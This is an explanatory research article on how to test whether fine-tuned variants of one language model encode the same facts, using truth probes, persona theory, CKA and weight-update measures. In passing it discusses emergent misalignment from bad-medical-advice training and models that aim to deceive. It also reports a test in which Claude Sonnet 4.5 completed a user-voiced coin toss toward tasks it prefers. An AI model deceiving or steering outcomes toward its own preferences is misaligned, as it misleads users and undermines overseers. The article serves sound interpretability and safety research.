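# Measuring whether fine-tuned variants of a language model share one world model

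## What it means for fine-tuned variants to share a world model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most models in use are variants, which developers made by training an existing network further for a product, a profession or a character. Variants of one network can produce text that suggests quite different views of the world. Researchers compare them to find out whether they also encode facts differently. If two variants encode facts in the same way, a lie detector that engineers built for one has a fair chance of working on the other; otherwise, the engineers have to build a new one.

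### From one network to several variants

During pretraining, the network receives the opening of a passage and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It gives chatbots their conversational manner, and the network at that stage is called an instruction-tuned checkpoint. Fine-tuning can change the full weight matrices or use small adapters. The best-known adapter method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original matrices unchanged and learns a compact correction to each. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) counts both as full-model fine-tuning, since both can affect every layer.

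The base model of a set of variants is the network they were fine-tuned from. Many papers use the term only for the purely pretrained checkpoint, so researchers comparing variants have to state which checkpoint they mean.

A language model processes text in a series of computations called layers. Each token becomes a vector, each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and transforms the result, and the last vector determines the prediction (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The intermediate vectors are called activations. To find out what they encode, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations alone. When a probe for truth succeeds, true and false statements separate along a line in activation space called the truth direction.

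Three hypothetical variants, all fine-tuned from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint, illustrate the question. The Darwin variant was trained on in-character answers to speak as Charles Darwin in 1882, and it denies all knowledge of DNA. The cake variant was trained on documents that presuppose cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. The medical variant was trained on examples of harmful medical advice. All three have real counterparts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied historical characters and bad medical advice, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted the claim about cakes. Both teams worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

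### World model, belief and persona

The world model of a language model is the information about how things are that the model encodes and uses across many tasks, whatever it outputs in one role. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the idea a testable form. Divide the network in two, so that f₁ turns a text into activations and f₂ turns activations into output. The text itself came from some state of the world, w, by a process of observing and writing, α. The activations contain a world model if a simple function g, for instance a linear probe, recovers from them the same simplified description φ(w) that a person could give by looking at the world directly:

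φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

One of Li and colleagues' examples is a network that learned to continue Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. When researchers held that neuron at zero, the continuations were negative, and when they held it at one, the continuations were positive. The intervention matters because activations have so many dimensions that some linear map will pick out an aspect of the world that the rest of the network doesn't use. Li and colleagues call a world model causal when it passes such a test. They call it learned if no equally simple function could compute the same description of the world from the raw input, and emergent if the output the task requires doesn't already contain that description. Accurate behaviour alone isn't enough to show a world model, since a lookup table can predict every position in tic-tac-toe.

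The definition covers one network, but it can be extended to two variants in a strict or a loose sense. In the strict sense, the same g recovers the same description from both variants. In the loose sense, each variant needs its own g, but the descriptions agree. These senses can differ widely. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small networks from scratch on geometric questions about 5,075 cities. A network that learned distances arranged the cities in threads, and one that learned angles arranged them in a flat sheet, yet linear probes could recover map coordinates from most of the networks. Li and colleagues also suspect that a general-purpose system has only local world models, each applying to some inputs. If so, two variants may share a world model in one domain and differ in another.

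Belief is shorthand for a proposition that a model represents as true, defends when challenged and reasons from. Sturgeon and colleagues use the word this way and say they take no position on whether models literally hold beliefs. Slocum and colleagues measure much the same properties and call them belief depth. Tests of the cake variant would check whether a probe scores "cakes bake at 450°F" like a true statement, whether the variant stands by the figure when a user objects, and whether it writes 450 into code for a smart oven when asked only for code.

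Researchers can compare variants without settling whether a language model can know anything, and without a complete theory of belief. They apply the same tests to both networks, and the results, such as whether the oven code contains 350 or 450, don't depend on how belief is defined. Some critics hold that a system whose only task is to predict text cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth as a by-product. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sketches a more ambitious project, in which researchers would use a complete theory of what it takes to have a belief to derive a system's beliefs from its algorithmic state.

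Comparing variants requires sound tests of their internal representations. Herrmann and Levinstein call a representation belief-like to the degree that it is accurate on questions where the model ought to be right, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model, so that altering it alters the output. Their earlier work on published probes shows why checking accuracy alone is not enough. Probes that got over 80% of common facts right fell to between 40% and 60% when the data also included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", because they had found something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require that beliefs stay the same while training changes the weights, so whether variants agree remains an empirical question.

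A persona is a character that a model enacts, with a voice, traits and professed opinions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a stable profile that an observer could recognise again in another conversation, which excludes many passing roles. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the network to an author. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake, and the line would read the same either way. Similarly, when the Darwin variant denies DNA, a researcher can't tell from the denial alone whether the network shares the mistake, and has to look for other evidence.

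### The possible answers

A comparison has to tell apart five situations.

- The variants differ only in style. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes characters on one model that felt distinct to talk to while giving substantially the same advice. Asked about trouble with a coworker, a sceptical character added precautions, such as documenting the problem before involving a manager, around a core that the characters had in common.
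- They enact different personas over the same knowledge. The Darwin variant would deny DNA in character, while its activations still marked the modern facts as true and a change of role brought them back.
- A few beliefs differ. The cake variant would depart from its base model on oven temperatures and on whatever follows from them, such as safety rules in bakeries or the cost of maintaining ovens, and on little else.
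- The treatment of truth has shifted broadly. False claims far from medicine would then look more like true ones inside the medical variant, and it would defend them.
- Training has damaged knowledge. The variant loses facts and gains no rival ones, so its wrong answers scatter and no alternative picture of the world predicts them.

A real case can fall under more than one item on the list. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but it also identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Even a single set of weights does not give the same answers on every run. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asked a model for probabilities after it had begun to reason about a case. Answers that followed the same stretch of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed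 different stretches, although evidence from one run usually still helped to predict another. A difference between two variants is therefore evidence that their world models differ only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same variant.

### Selecting a character or rewriting knowledge

The persona selection account gives a reason to expect shared knowledge. Predicting a story, a speech or a forum quarrel requires a model of the people in it, so pretraining teaches a network to simulate a great many characters. Later training, according to Marks and colleagues, selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that answers users. The formal statement in *The persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. In symbols, for an input x, a reply y and a hypothesis h about the Assistant's character:

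P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h)

On this account, fine-tuning shifts weight toward the characters most likely to have given the training replies. The result is still a distribution over characters, which the current conversation narrows further. In one example, a model that learned to use archaic bird names then stated that the United States has 38 states. A nineteenth-century speaker would do both, and the update does not require the network to lose the modern figure.

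The account predicts the second situation on the list for the Darwin variant, a new persona over old knowledge. It predicts something similar for the medical variant, because bad advice is evidence of a malicious or sarcastic character, and such a character would behave badly on other subjects too (the pattern known as emergent misalignment). The medical variant should still have correct medical knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs. The account predicts less about the cake variant, whose training documents contain no Assistant. After training on them, a network might represent 450°F as true or only as what such documents tend to state.

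Some evidence from inside networks fits the account. Researchers extracted Anthropic's *assistant axis*, the direction in activation space that marks Assistant-like behaviour, and found that it looked very similar in pretrained checkpoints and their post-trained counterparts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, extracted from pretraining checkpoints, still steer the finished model. Marks and colleagues caution that features that survive from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret with current tools, which would bias the evidence toward reuse.

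Alternatively, further training may rewrite what the network encodes. Marks and colleagues cite evidence for and against this. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data. In another, small pretrained models seemed to learn from scratch to solve hard chess puzzles. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that post-training left facts stored in the same places and the truth direction nearly unchanged, but also developed some new representations of knowledge. New knowledge may also remain separate from what the network already encodes. When Park taught a network about invented cities through distance questions alone, the network could use those cities to answer distance questions but not in any of its other tasks.

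Changes beyond style aren't enough to decide between the two views. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained ten models on replies to a fixed set of situations, with different replies for each of six beliefs. Words naming a belief occurred in at most 1.2% of the replies. The models' answers still moved toward the trained belief on core belief statements and on four other levels outside the training, including coping and attribution. Either a rewritten network or an unaltered one playing a character who holds the belief would answer this way.

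Text outside the Assistant's own lines offers a better test. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message, written in a user's voice, that said a coin toss would decide which of two tasks to assign. The model completed the message with the side that led to a task it prefers in 88% of cases, and with the side that led to a harmful request in 1%. The pretrained checkpoint typically stayed near even odds across versions of the test. Post-training had changed more than the Assistant's speech, though Marks and colleagues regard such observations as weak evidence either way. They leave open how much of a model's behaviour their account explains, and think that heavier post-training could weaken the account.

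The sharpest disagreement is about the medical variant. Marks and colleagues interpret emergent misalignment as the selection of a nastier character. Sturgeon and colleagues propose that role-play selects a persona, while training on harmful advice partly changes the model's view of the world.

### What variants can share, and how to measure it

Sharing a world model can mean sharing weights, activation geometry, concepts, endorsed propositions or errors, and each needs its own measure.

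| What the variants share | Measure | What can differ all the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Similarity scores on the weight matrices | A small adapter can install a new persona or a new fact |
| Geometry of activations | Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two sets of activations are in overall shape | One changed belief hardly moves a score that covers thousands of texts |
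| Concepts | A crosscoder, a dictionary of features learned jointly from two models' activations | Both variants can have the concept of oven temperature and attach different numbers to it |
| Endorsed propositions | Truth probes carried from one variant to the other; activation patching, which copies activations between models to see whether the output follows; questions and challenges | Voice, values, and any fact missing from the test |
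| Errors | Error agreement, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong | Beliefs on every question that either model gets right |

The inferences also fail in the other direction. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weight matrices but not the network's function, so models with dissimilar weights can have identical beliefs. Park's networks gave noticeably different CKA scores even when two of them had learned the same task from different random starting points. The Darwin variant could give the same wrong answers as the medical variant on a physics exam, because both inherited a gap from their base model, while the two differed on whether a dangerous dose is safe.

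## Choosing variants, test inputs and controls

Suppose a researcher compares the Darwin variant with its base model, an instruction-tuned checkpoint, and gets a CKA score of 0.95. If two copies of the Darwin variant that differ only in random seed also score 0.95 against each other, the persona changed the activations no more than a rerun would. If the two copies score 0.999, the persona changed the activations much more than a rerun would. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated activations still get positive CKA scores, which rise as networks get wider and samples get smaller, so zero isn't a natural reference point.

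### Five controls

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how large a change has to be before a similarity measure detects it. They deleted principal components (the directions along which the activations vary) from the final-layer activations of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once the distance between the damaged and original activations exceeded the distance between two networks pretrained with different seeds. CKA passed that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a probe for the sentiment of film reviews had dropped from 80% accuracy to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure that rotates one set of activations onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch, passed the threshold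 at about 85%, with the probe at 70%.

A representation can therefore lose a lot of information and still have a high CKA score. But Ding and colleagues' threshold comes from separate pretraining runs, whereas variants start from the same weights. The right baseline for a variant is a second fine-tune from the same checkpoint, which should set a stricter threshold. Four other controls address different objections.

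| Control | Explanation it rules out |
| --- | --- |
| The same fine-tune, run again with another seed | The difference is ordinary variation between training runs |
| A fine-tune on neutral data of equal size | Any further training of that length would have had the effect |
| The unmodified model under a persona prompt | Instructions alone produce the effect, with no change to the weights |
| An unrelated model of similar accuracy | The two variants look alike only because both are competent |
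| A variant with a known planted change | The measure is too blunt to register a change of this kind |

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, combined several of these in one experiment. They generated four sets of documents about how people use chatbots. The sets covered the same 1,625 scenarios in the same genres but gave users different main motives: helping others, exploiting others, getting ahead by legitimate means, or simply finishing the task. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an instruction-tuned model, on each set with three seeds. Because the scenarios and genres match, a difference between two of these variants should come from the motive or from chance, and comparing seeds gives a rough idea of how much is chance. In a game where the model could give money away and get nothing back, the amount it gave varied considerably across seeds of the exploitation variant,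 so a single run would have been unreliable.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) therefore also measures consistency, or how often two fine-tunes of one pretrained model give the same prediction for the same input. Two fine-tunes that are both 90% accurate may agree on as few as 80% of the inputs if they fail on different ones.

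Kumar and colleagues' neutral control was a variant trained on ordinary web text alone. It endorsed claims that users are exploitative 13.3% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a variant in which documents about exploitation replaced 1% of the training text. Such documents are also gloomy, so the team trained two more variants on emotional accounts of good and bad luck that was nobody's fault. Those variants portrayed the user as manipulative in 4% of their descriptions, compared with 36% for the exploitation variant. It also matters that training sets are the same size. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a character on 7,049 examples, the same number as in their set of bad medical advice. When challenged, the Llama variant trained on bad advice stood by its false claims 46% of the time and the character variant did so 3% of the time, so a longer training run can't explain the difference.

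Without a prompt-only control, an effect that comes mostly from the persona prompt can look like a product of fine-tuning. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, historical personas lowered the truth probe's scores, but less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for those the character would have rejected. The difference was 0.86 on the probe's raw scale when the team only prompted the unmodified Llama model, and 0.93 when they also fine-tuned it.

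Prompts need their own controls. When the team replaced the prompt with 32 facts from a character's biography, the difference was 0.88 on Llama. A random mix of facts about other characters still produced a difference of 0.67, so most of the effect didn't depend on the particular character. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the mixed facts produced no such effect.

The unrelated model is a control for similarity that could arise without a shared origin. Two good models agree about most things because both are right, and their activations may be alike for the same reason. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared vision models with language models and found that agreement about which items are related generally grows with model capacity. A weak unrelated model would therefore make the variants' shared origin look more important than it is.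 If the Darwin variant scores 0.95 against its base model and an equally accurate unrelated model scores 0.6, shared origin is a plausible source of the difference.

Models with a planted difference can be used to test a similarity measure. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) trained groups of five models with known differences between the groups, and checked whether 24 similarity measures scored models within a group as more alike than models from different groups. In one test the groups differed in how reliably an artificial clue in the training data indicated the right answer. No measure was best in every setting. CKA ranked first overall for language models, but eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. Even for language models, it did poorly on the artificial clue test, where it separated groups of BERT models with a score of only 0.38 out of a perfect 1,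 though it separated groups of one vision model perfectly. For questions about belief, the cake variant is a suitable planted change. If a measure can't tell it from a variant trained on neutral text, that measure can't be used to show that the Darwin variant's beliefs are intact.

### Building the statement set

Most tests of belief start from a list of statements, and a carelessly chosen list can by itself produce a difference between variants. Sturgeon and colleagues sorted their statements by whether each claim is true today and whether the character would have accepted it. The same scheme works for an implanted fact. The claims in this table are illustrations, except for the one about the aether.

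| Kind of claim | Darwin variant | Cake variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False, but the training favours it | The luminiferous aether transmits light waves | Cakes bake at 450°F |
| False, same topic, and the training doesn't favour it | Light crosses any distance instantly | Cakes bake at 150°F |
| True, but the training conflicts with it | DNA carries inherited traits | Cakes bake at 350°F |
| True, same topic, and the training leaves it alone | Light travels faster than sound | Most cake batter contains flour |
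| Unrelated to the training | Paris is the capital of France | The Pacific is the largest ocean |

The comparison between the first two rows matters most. Both contain falsehoods on the same topic, so if training raises their probe scores equally, the variant may only be scoring falsehoods, or any sentence about ovens, higher than before. A change of belief should raise scores in the first row more than in the second, and lower them in the third. The last row shows how far the change has spread.

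For each character, Sturgeon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 120 claims per category. In the two main categories, half the claims concerned the character's own field and half concerned the general knowledge of the period. Every claim had to be a simple sentence of under 30 words that made sense by itself. Claims could not include hedges, "I believe" or "scientists agree that", because such phrases could shift a score without changing the fact being claimed.

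The team couldn't closely match modern truths that a character would have rejected with truths the character would have accepted, and they warn that this comparison is more open to confounding. Their statements for the bad-advice variants also mix factual and moral claims. One pair, for example, is "stealing is wrong" and "stealing is smart". A higher score for the second could reflect different values rather than a different world model, so claims about dates, places and quantities are safer evidence.

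Negated test sentences reveal probes that respond to wording. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes at layers 4 to 10 classified new sentences of that form as true or false almost perfectly, but systematically reversed the labels on negated ones. Probes in the middle layers classified both kinds well. The early activations mostly reflected truth in combination with whether the sentence contained "not", and the network separated the two only in later layers.

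For the cake variant, the score for "Cakes bake at 450°F" should rise and the score for "Cakes do not bake at 450°F" should fall. If both rise, the probe may be responding to words that the variant saw often in training. Kumar and colleagues ran this check on their planted beliefs. They fitted a truth direction to the unmodified model using statements about cities and translations, half of them negated, and applied it unchanged to the variants. In each variant, the account of users from that variant's own documents scored as more true than the three rival accounts. The result also held for negated statements.

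The list also needs negations of ordinary facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains probes on affirmative statements in six topics, tests them on negations of the same facts, and proposes that failures depend more on the network than on the probe. If so, fine-tuning could change how a variant represents "not" without changing its beliefs.

Testing several paraphrases of a claim guards against mistaking a memorised sentence for a belief, so Kumar and colleagues averaged over five framings of each claim. The paraphrases should be equally hard to check. "Cakes bake at 450°F" and "Cakes bake at 100 degrees above 350°F" state the same temperature, but the second requires addition, so a low score on it could reflect trouble with the addition. Poulis and colleagues' probes worked well on single facts but poorly when the model had to count. A probe trained to judge statements about how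 many of two cities lie in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Tokens, templates and layers

Instruction-tuned models normally receive text inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show who is speaking, and this template changes the activations. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. The bare version ended in a full stop and the other in a colon, but the result held when both ended in a full stop.

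A single character in a test input can affect the results. In Park's city study, cities whose ID numbers began with zero formed their own clusters. Park suspects that the network had learned to treat a leading zero as the mark of a label, because no numerical answer began with zero. Park left those cities out of the analysis.

Every variant should receive exactly the same tokens, and the researcher should take the activations at the same position in each. The Darwin variant may normally run with a persona prompt, while its base model runs without one. Testing both models with and without the prompt separates its effect from the effect of the weights.

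Sturgeon and colleagues found that the chat template shifted all scores up or down together, so they avoided treating raw scores as degrees of belief. Instead, they compared matched categories or used calibrated lift. Calibrated lift is how much a statement's score changes after training, measured on a scale where the model's average score is 0 for false statements and 1 for true statements.

The choice of layer needs the same care. Poulis and colleagues found no layer that suited every task. The truth of simple facts became readable in the early to middle layers, and the truth of arithmetic later. A researcher who looks at all 32 layers of a network before choosing one has 32 chances to find a layer where two variants look alike or different.

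Searching over pairs of layers makes this worse. Two 32-layer networks offer 1,024 pairs, and many studies report only the best match. For activations that have nothing to do with each other, Gröger and colleagues derive a limit on the expected best score:

E[best score] ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

Here μ is the average chance score of a single pair, σ describes the spread of chance scores, C is a constant and M is the number of pairs. The limit rises with M, so deeper networks can look more alike just because they have more pairs to search. The similarity between neighbouring layers reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. A study that reports the best pair has to take its chance baseline from the same search. Gröger et al. and You et al. both do this by repeating the whole search on data with shuffled pairings.

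Variants of one base model usually have the same number of layers, so a researcher can compare layer 20 with layer 20 without searching over pairs of layers. The researcher still has to choose which layer to report, and should do so using statements that are outside the comparison but in the same format as the test. Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on all but one of several collections of true and false statements and tested them on the remaining collection. Among layers 18 to 32 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, layer 30 did best. But those probes were trained on plain text, and when the team put held-out statements into the chat template, the same kind of probe fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56, it still ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time. They report results from both layers, and those from layer 56 deserve more trust.

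### A study with a known world

Nobody knows in advance whether two commercial models have learned the same world. Park's study removed this uncertainty by drawing all the training data from one flat map of the 5,075 cities. Park set seven geometric tasks on the map: the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle, an angle, a compass direction, the perimeter of a polygon, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two line segments cross. A typical example was "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The networks never saw coordinates, and the cities' ID numbers were random, so a network could work out where a city lay only by combining many answers.

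Park first trained six-layer networks on one task each. Networks trained only on the line-crossing task failed to learn it. For the other six tasks, linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates, more cleanly for some tasks than for others. The geometry differed between tasks. Besides the threads and the flat sheet already described, compass directions produced separate regional clusters, and the inside-or-outside task produced a diffuse cloud. CKA between networks trained on different tasks went as low as 0.48, and it varied substantially even between networks trained on the same task with different seeds.

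Training on more tasks made the networks more alike, even when they had no task in common. Among seven two-task combinations that Park compared closely, every pair had a geometric similarity above 0.84. For networks trained on separate sets of two or three tasks, average similarity levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. Park takes this as partial support for the idea that fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for one. The map was the same throughout, so the gap between 0.48 and 0.85 comes from the tasks the networks were trained on, and low geometric similarity doesn't show that two models learned different worlds.

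In the second half of the study, Park fine-tuned a network trained on all seven tasks, using questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic mixed with some of the original data. Fine-tuning on angle questions let the network use the new cities to a significant extent in every task, but fine-tuning on distance questions let it use them only for distances. Park then combined tasks in pairs and expected each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks, but pairs that included distance tended to do worse.

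Results from a probe trained on 4,000 of the original cities hint at the reason. Its errors in locating the invented cities were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning had included distance questions. A network trained on the invented cities from the start of pretraining placed them as accurately as any others, so their location wasn't the cause. Fine-tuning had apparently stored the new cities outside the existing map. A probe trained on old facts can therefore miss a new fact that a variant uses, and questions from a single task can make a fact look better integrated than it is.

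Park describes the link between geometry and integration as a correlation, found in tiny networks that shared one architecture. Those networks started from random weights, while fine-tuned variants inherit their geometry from a common base model, so a low score between two variants is more surprising than one between two of Park's networks. A new task could still be the cause, though.

Larger models show a similar split between content and geometry. A study by You and colleagues first counted how often two models pick the same nearest neighbours for an item, then also required the distances to those neighbours to match. Agreement weakened as the distance requirement became stricter. A researcher who gets a low CKA score for two variants can run the same check on neighbours and fit a separate probe to each variant to see whether both still encode the same facts.

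## Comparing weights and activations

Researchers can compare weights without any test texts by subtracting each of the base model's weight matrices from the variant's matching matrix and examining the difference, ΔW, called the update. When they compare activations, the result depends on which test texts they choose. Both comparisons can help show where a model came from, but they are much weaker evidence about what it treats as true.

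### Small updates with large effects

The usual measure of an update's size is its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the norm of the original weights. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured seven published pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints and found updates of 1% to 13%. In OLMo 2 1B, whose developers published every stage of its training, fine-tuning on example answers changed the weights by 9.8%, which was almost all of the change. The later stages, preference training and then reinforcement learning, each changed the weights by less than 0.5%. Specialist models for mathematics and code, which had much longer further training, had updates about as large as the original weights.

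The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on performance. Altaf tested Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The pretrained checkpoint solved 59.5% of the problems, and the instruction-tuned model solved 64.5%. Altaf also added random numbers to each matrix of the pretrained checkpoint, matching the overall size of the change from instruction tuning, and the score fell to between 4% and 6%.

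The effect of a weight update depends heavily on which input directions it responds to. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a norm of 1, and its strength spread evenly over all directions turns an input vector of length 1 into an output of length 1/√4096, or about 0.016. If an update of norm 0.05 responds to only one input direction, it adds 0.05 to the output for an input along that direction, about three times the original output, and nothing for an input at right angles to it. A random update of the same norm disturbs the output for every input by about 5%, and the disturbance recurs in every matrix.

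Real updates lie between these extremes. When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries), compared with 0.6% for random noise. If an update to the matrix above had the same share in its strongest direction, then for an input along that direction it would add about two thirds of the original output. So the cake variant's update could be small and still greatly change the network's response to oven temperatures.

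### Rank and sparsity

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions it uses. A standard decomposition gives each direction a strength, called a singular value and written σ. Real updates use every direction at least slightly, so researchers need a softer count, and the choice of count decides the answer. The threshold count includes every direction at least 1% as strong as the strongest. Stable rank divides the total energy by the energy of the strongest direction:

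stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … ) / σ₁²

Suppose an update has one direction of strength 10 and 99 of strength 1. Its threshold count is 100, but its stable rank is (100 + 99)/100, or about 2. Altaf's instruction update had a similar shape. Its threshold count was 97% of the maximum, close to the 99.6% for noise, so it looked almost random by that measure. Its stable rank was 9.7% of the maximum, against 43.6% for noise. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported updates of nearly full rank in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, and Altaf's result means that such updates can still have a few dominant directions.

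Fine-tuning a model to change one fact can produce a narrow update. In *Behemoth* (2026), a study of small models trained on synthetic data, full fine-tuning on a single edit put 95% of the change into fewer than 40 of 256 possible directions. But a narrow update doesn't show that only one fact changed, because Altaf got narrow updates from very different training sets. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction examples, Wikipedia articles and Python code produced updates with stable ranks between 9.3% and 9.7% of the maximum. Wikipedia text with its words in random order produced the narrowest update, at 4.2%, and Altaf doesn't know why.

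In one of Altaf's controls, two variants learned different things, but the shape of their weight updates didn't reveal the difference. Altaf trained a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and trained another on the same pairs with half of the labels swapped, so that it had no net preference to learn. The first model preferred the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs and the control did in 51%, about the rate of guessing. Yet the two updates had almost the same stable rank, and their main directions overlapped about as much as those of two runs with real labels. The test covered only one small model and fairly weak preference learning.

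The rank of the full weight matrices is less informative still. Some researchers had argued that post-training is superficial because it hardly changes the effective rank of the weights, another soft count of directions. Altaf found that the real update to Qwen3-0.6B changed the effective rank by 0.13%, while the random update that ruined the model's arithmetic changed it by 0.5%.

Sparsity is the share of weights that training leaves unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning leaves 70% to 95% of a model's weights unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement on newer checkpoints with a stricter test of equality. Fine-tuning on example answers left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 36% to 92%.

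Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the format loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. If a weight is 1 and training adds 0.003, the stored value is still 1. Developers use small steps in reinforcement learning because large ones make it unstable, so rounding erases many of the changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that the sparsity in a model with 30 billion parameters appeared when the software converted the weights to bf16. In the more precise copy that the training program kept, far more of the weights had changed. Altaf's first experiments stored weights in bf16, and 77% to 98% of them never changed.

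Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from one checkpoint but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 0.55 to 0.60, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected if the sets were independent. Rounding doesn't explain which weights change, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the starting checkpoint. Two variants can therefore change many of the same weights because they share a base model, even if they learned different things.

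### How linear CKA works

To compare activations, the researcher gives both models the same n texts and records one vector per text, at the same layer and token. The seventh number in one model's vector may not represent the same thing as the seventh in the other's. Linear CKA, the most common version of the measure, therefore compares how each model relates the texts to one another.

1. For each model, subtract from every feature its average over the texts.
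2. For every pair of texts, multiply their two vectors number by number and add up the products. This gives a table K for the first model and a table L for the second, each with n rows and n columns.
3. Multiply K and L cell by cell and add up the results.
4. Divide by the norms of the two tables, so that identical tables score 1.

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

For example, two models with a single feature each might process the same three statements. After centring, the first model's activations are −1, 0 and 1, and the second model's are −1, 1 and 0.

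| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K, first model | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| L, second model | 1, −1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Only the top left cell is nonzero in both tables, so the sum in step 3 is 1. Each table has four cells equal to 1 or −1, so each norm is √4, or 2. The score is 1/(2 × 2), or 0.25. The ordinary correlation here is 0.5, and with one feature, CKA is the square of that correlation.

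Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *REEF* that reordering a network's neurons or multiplying all of its activations by a constant does not change CKA. Rotating or reflecting the whole set of activations also leaves CKA unchanged. The main alternatives to CKA keep and discard different information.

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | Products between texts | Rotation, reflection, overall scale |
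| Procrustes distance | Positions, after the best rotation or reflection of one set onto the other | Rotation, reflection |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | The rank order of the distances between all pairs of texts | Exact distances |
| Neighbour overlap | Which k texts lie nearest to each text | Exact distances, and the arrangement of texts outside the neighbourhood |

These scores are not interchangeable, even when computed on the same activations. For the three statements above, CKA is 0.25, while RSA is −0.5 because the two statements farthest apart in the first model are among the closest in the second.

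### Two changes that CKA can miss

Suppose that one coordinate of a model's activations encodes truth, with 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and that a variant reverses the sign of this coordinate but keeps all the others. The coordinate's contribution to the cell of K for statements i and j changes from tᵢtⱼ to (−tᵢ)(−tⱼ), which is the same number, so K is unchanged and CKA is exactly 1. A reflection also preserves all distances, so Procrustes distance is 0, and RSA and neighbour overlap are perfect if they are computed with ordinary distances. Yet a truth probe trained on the original model would label every statement wrongly in the variant.

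If the later layers still use the coordinate as before, such a reversal makes the variant treat falsehoods as true. But if training has also reversed how those layers use it, the two changes cancel and the variant's beliefs stay the same. CKA can't distinguish these cases because it examines only one layer's activations, not how the rest of the network uses them.

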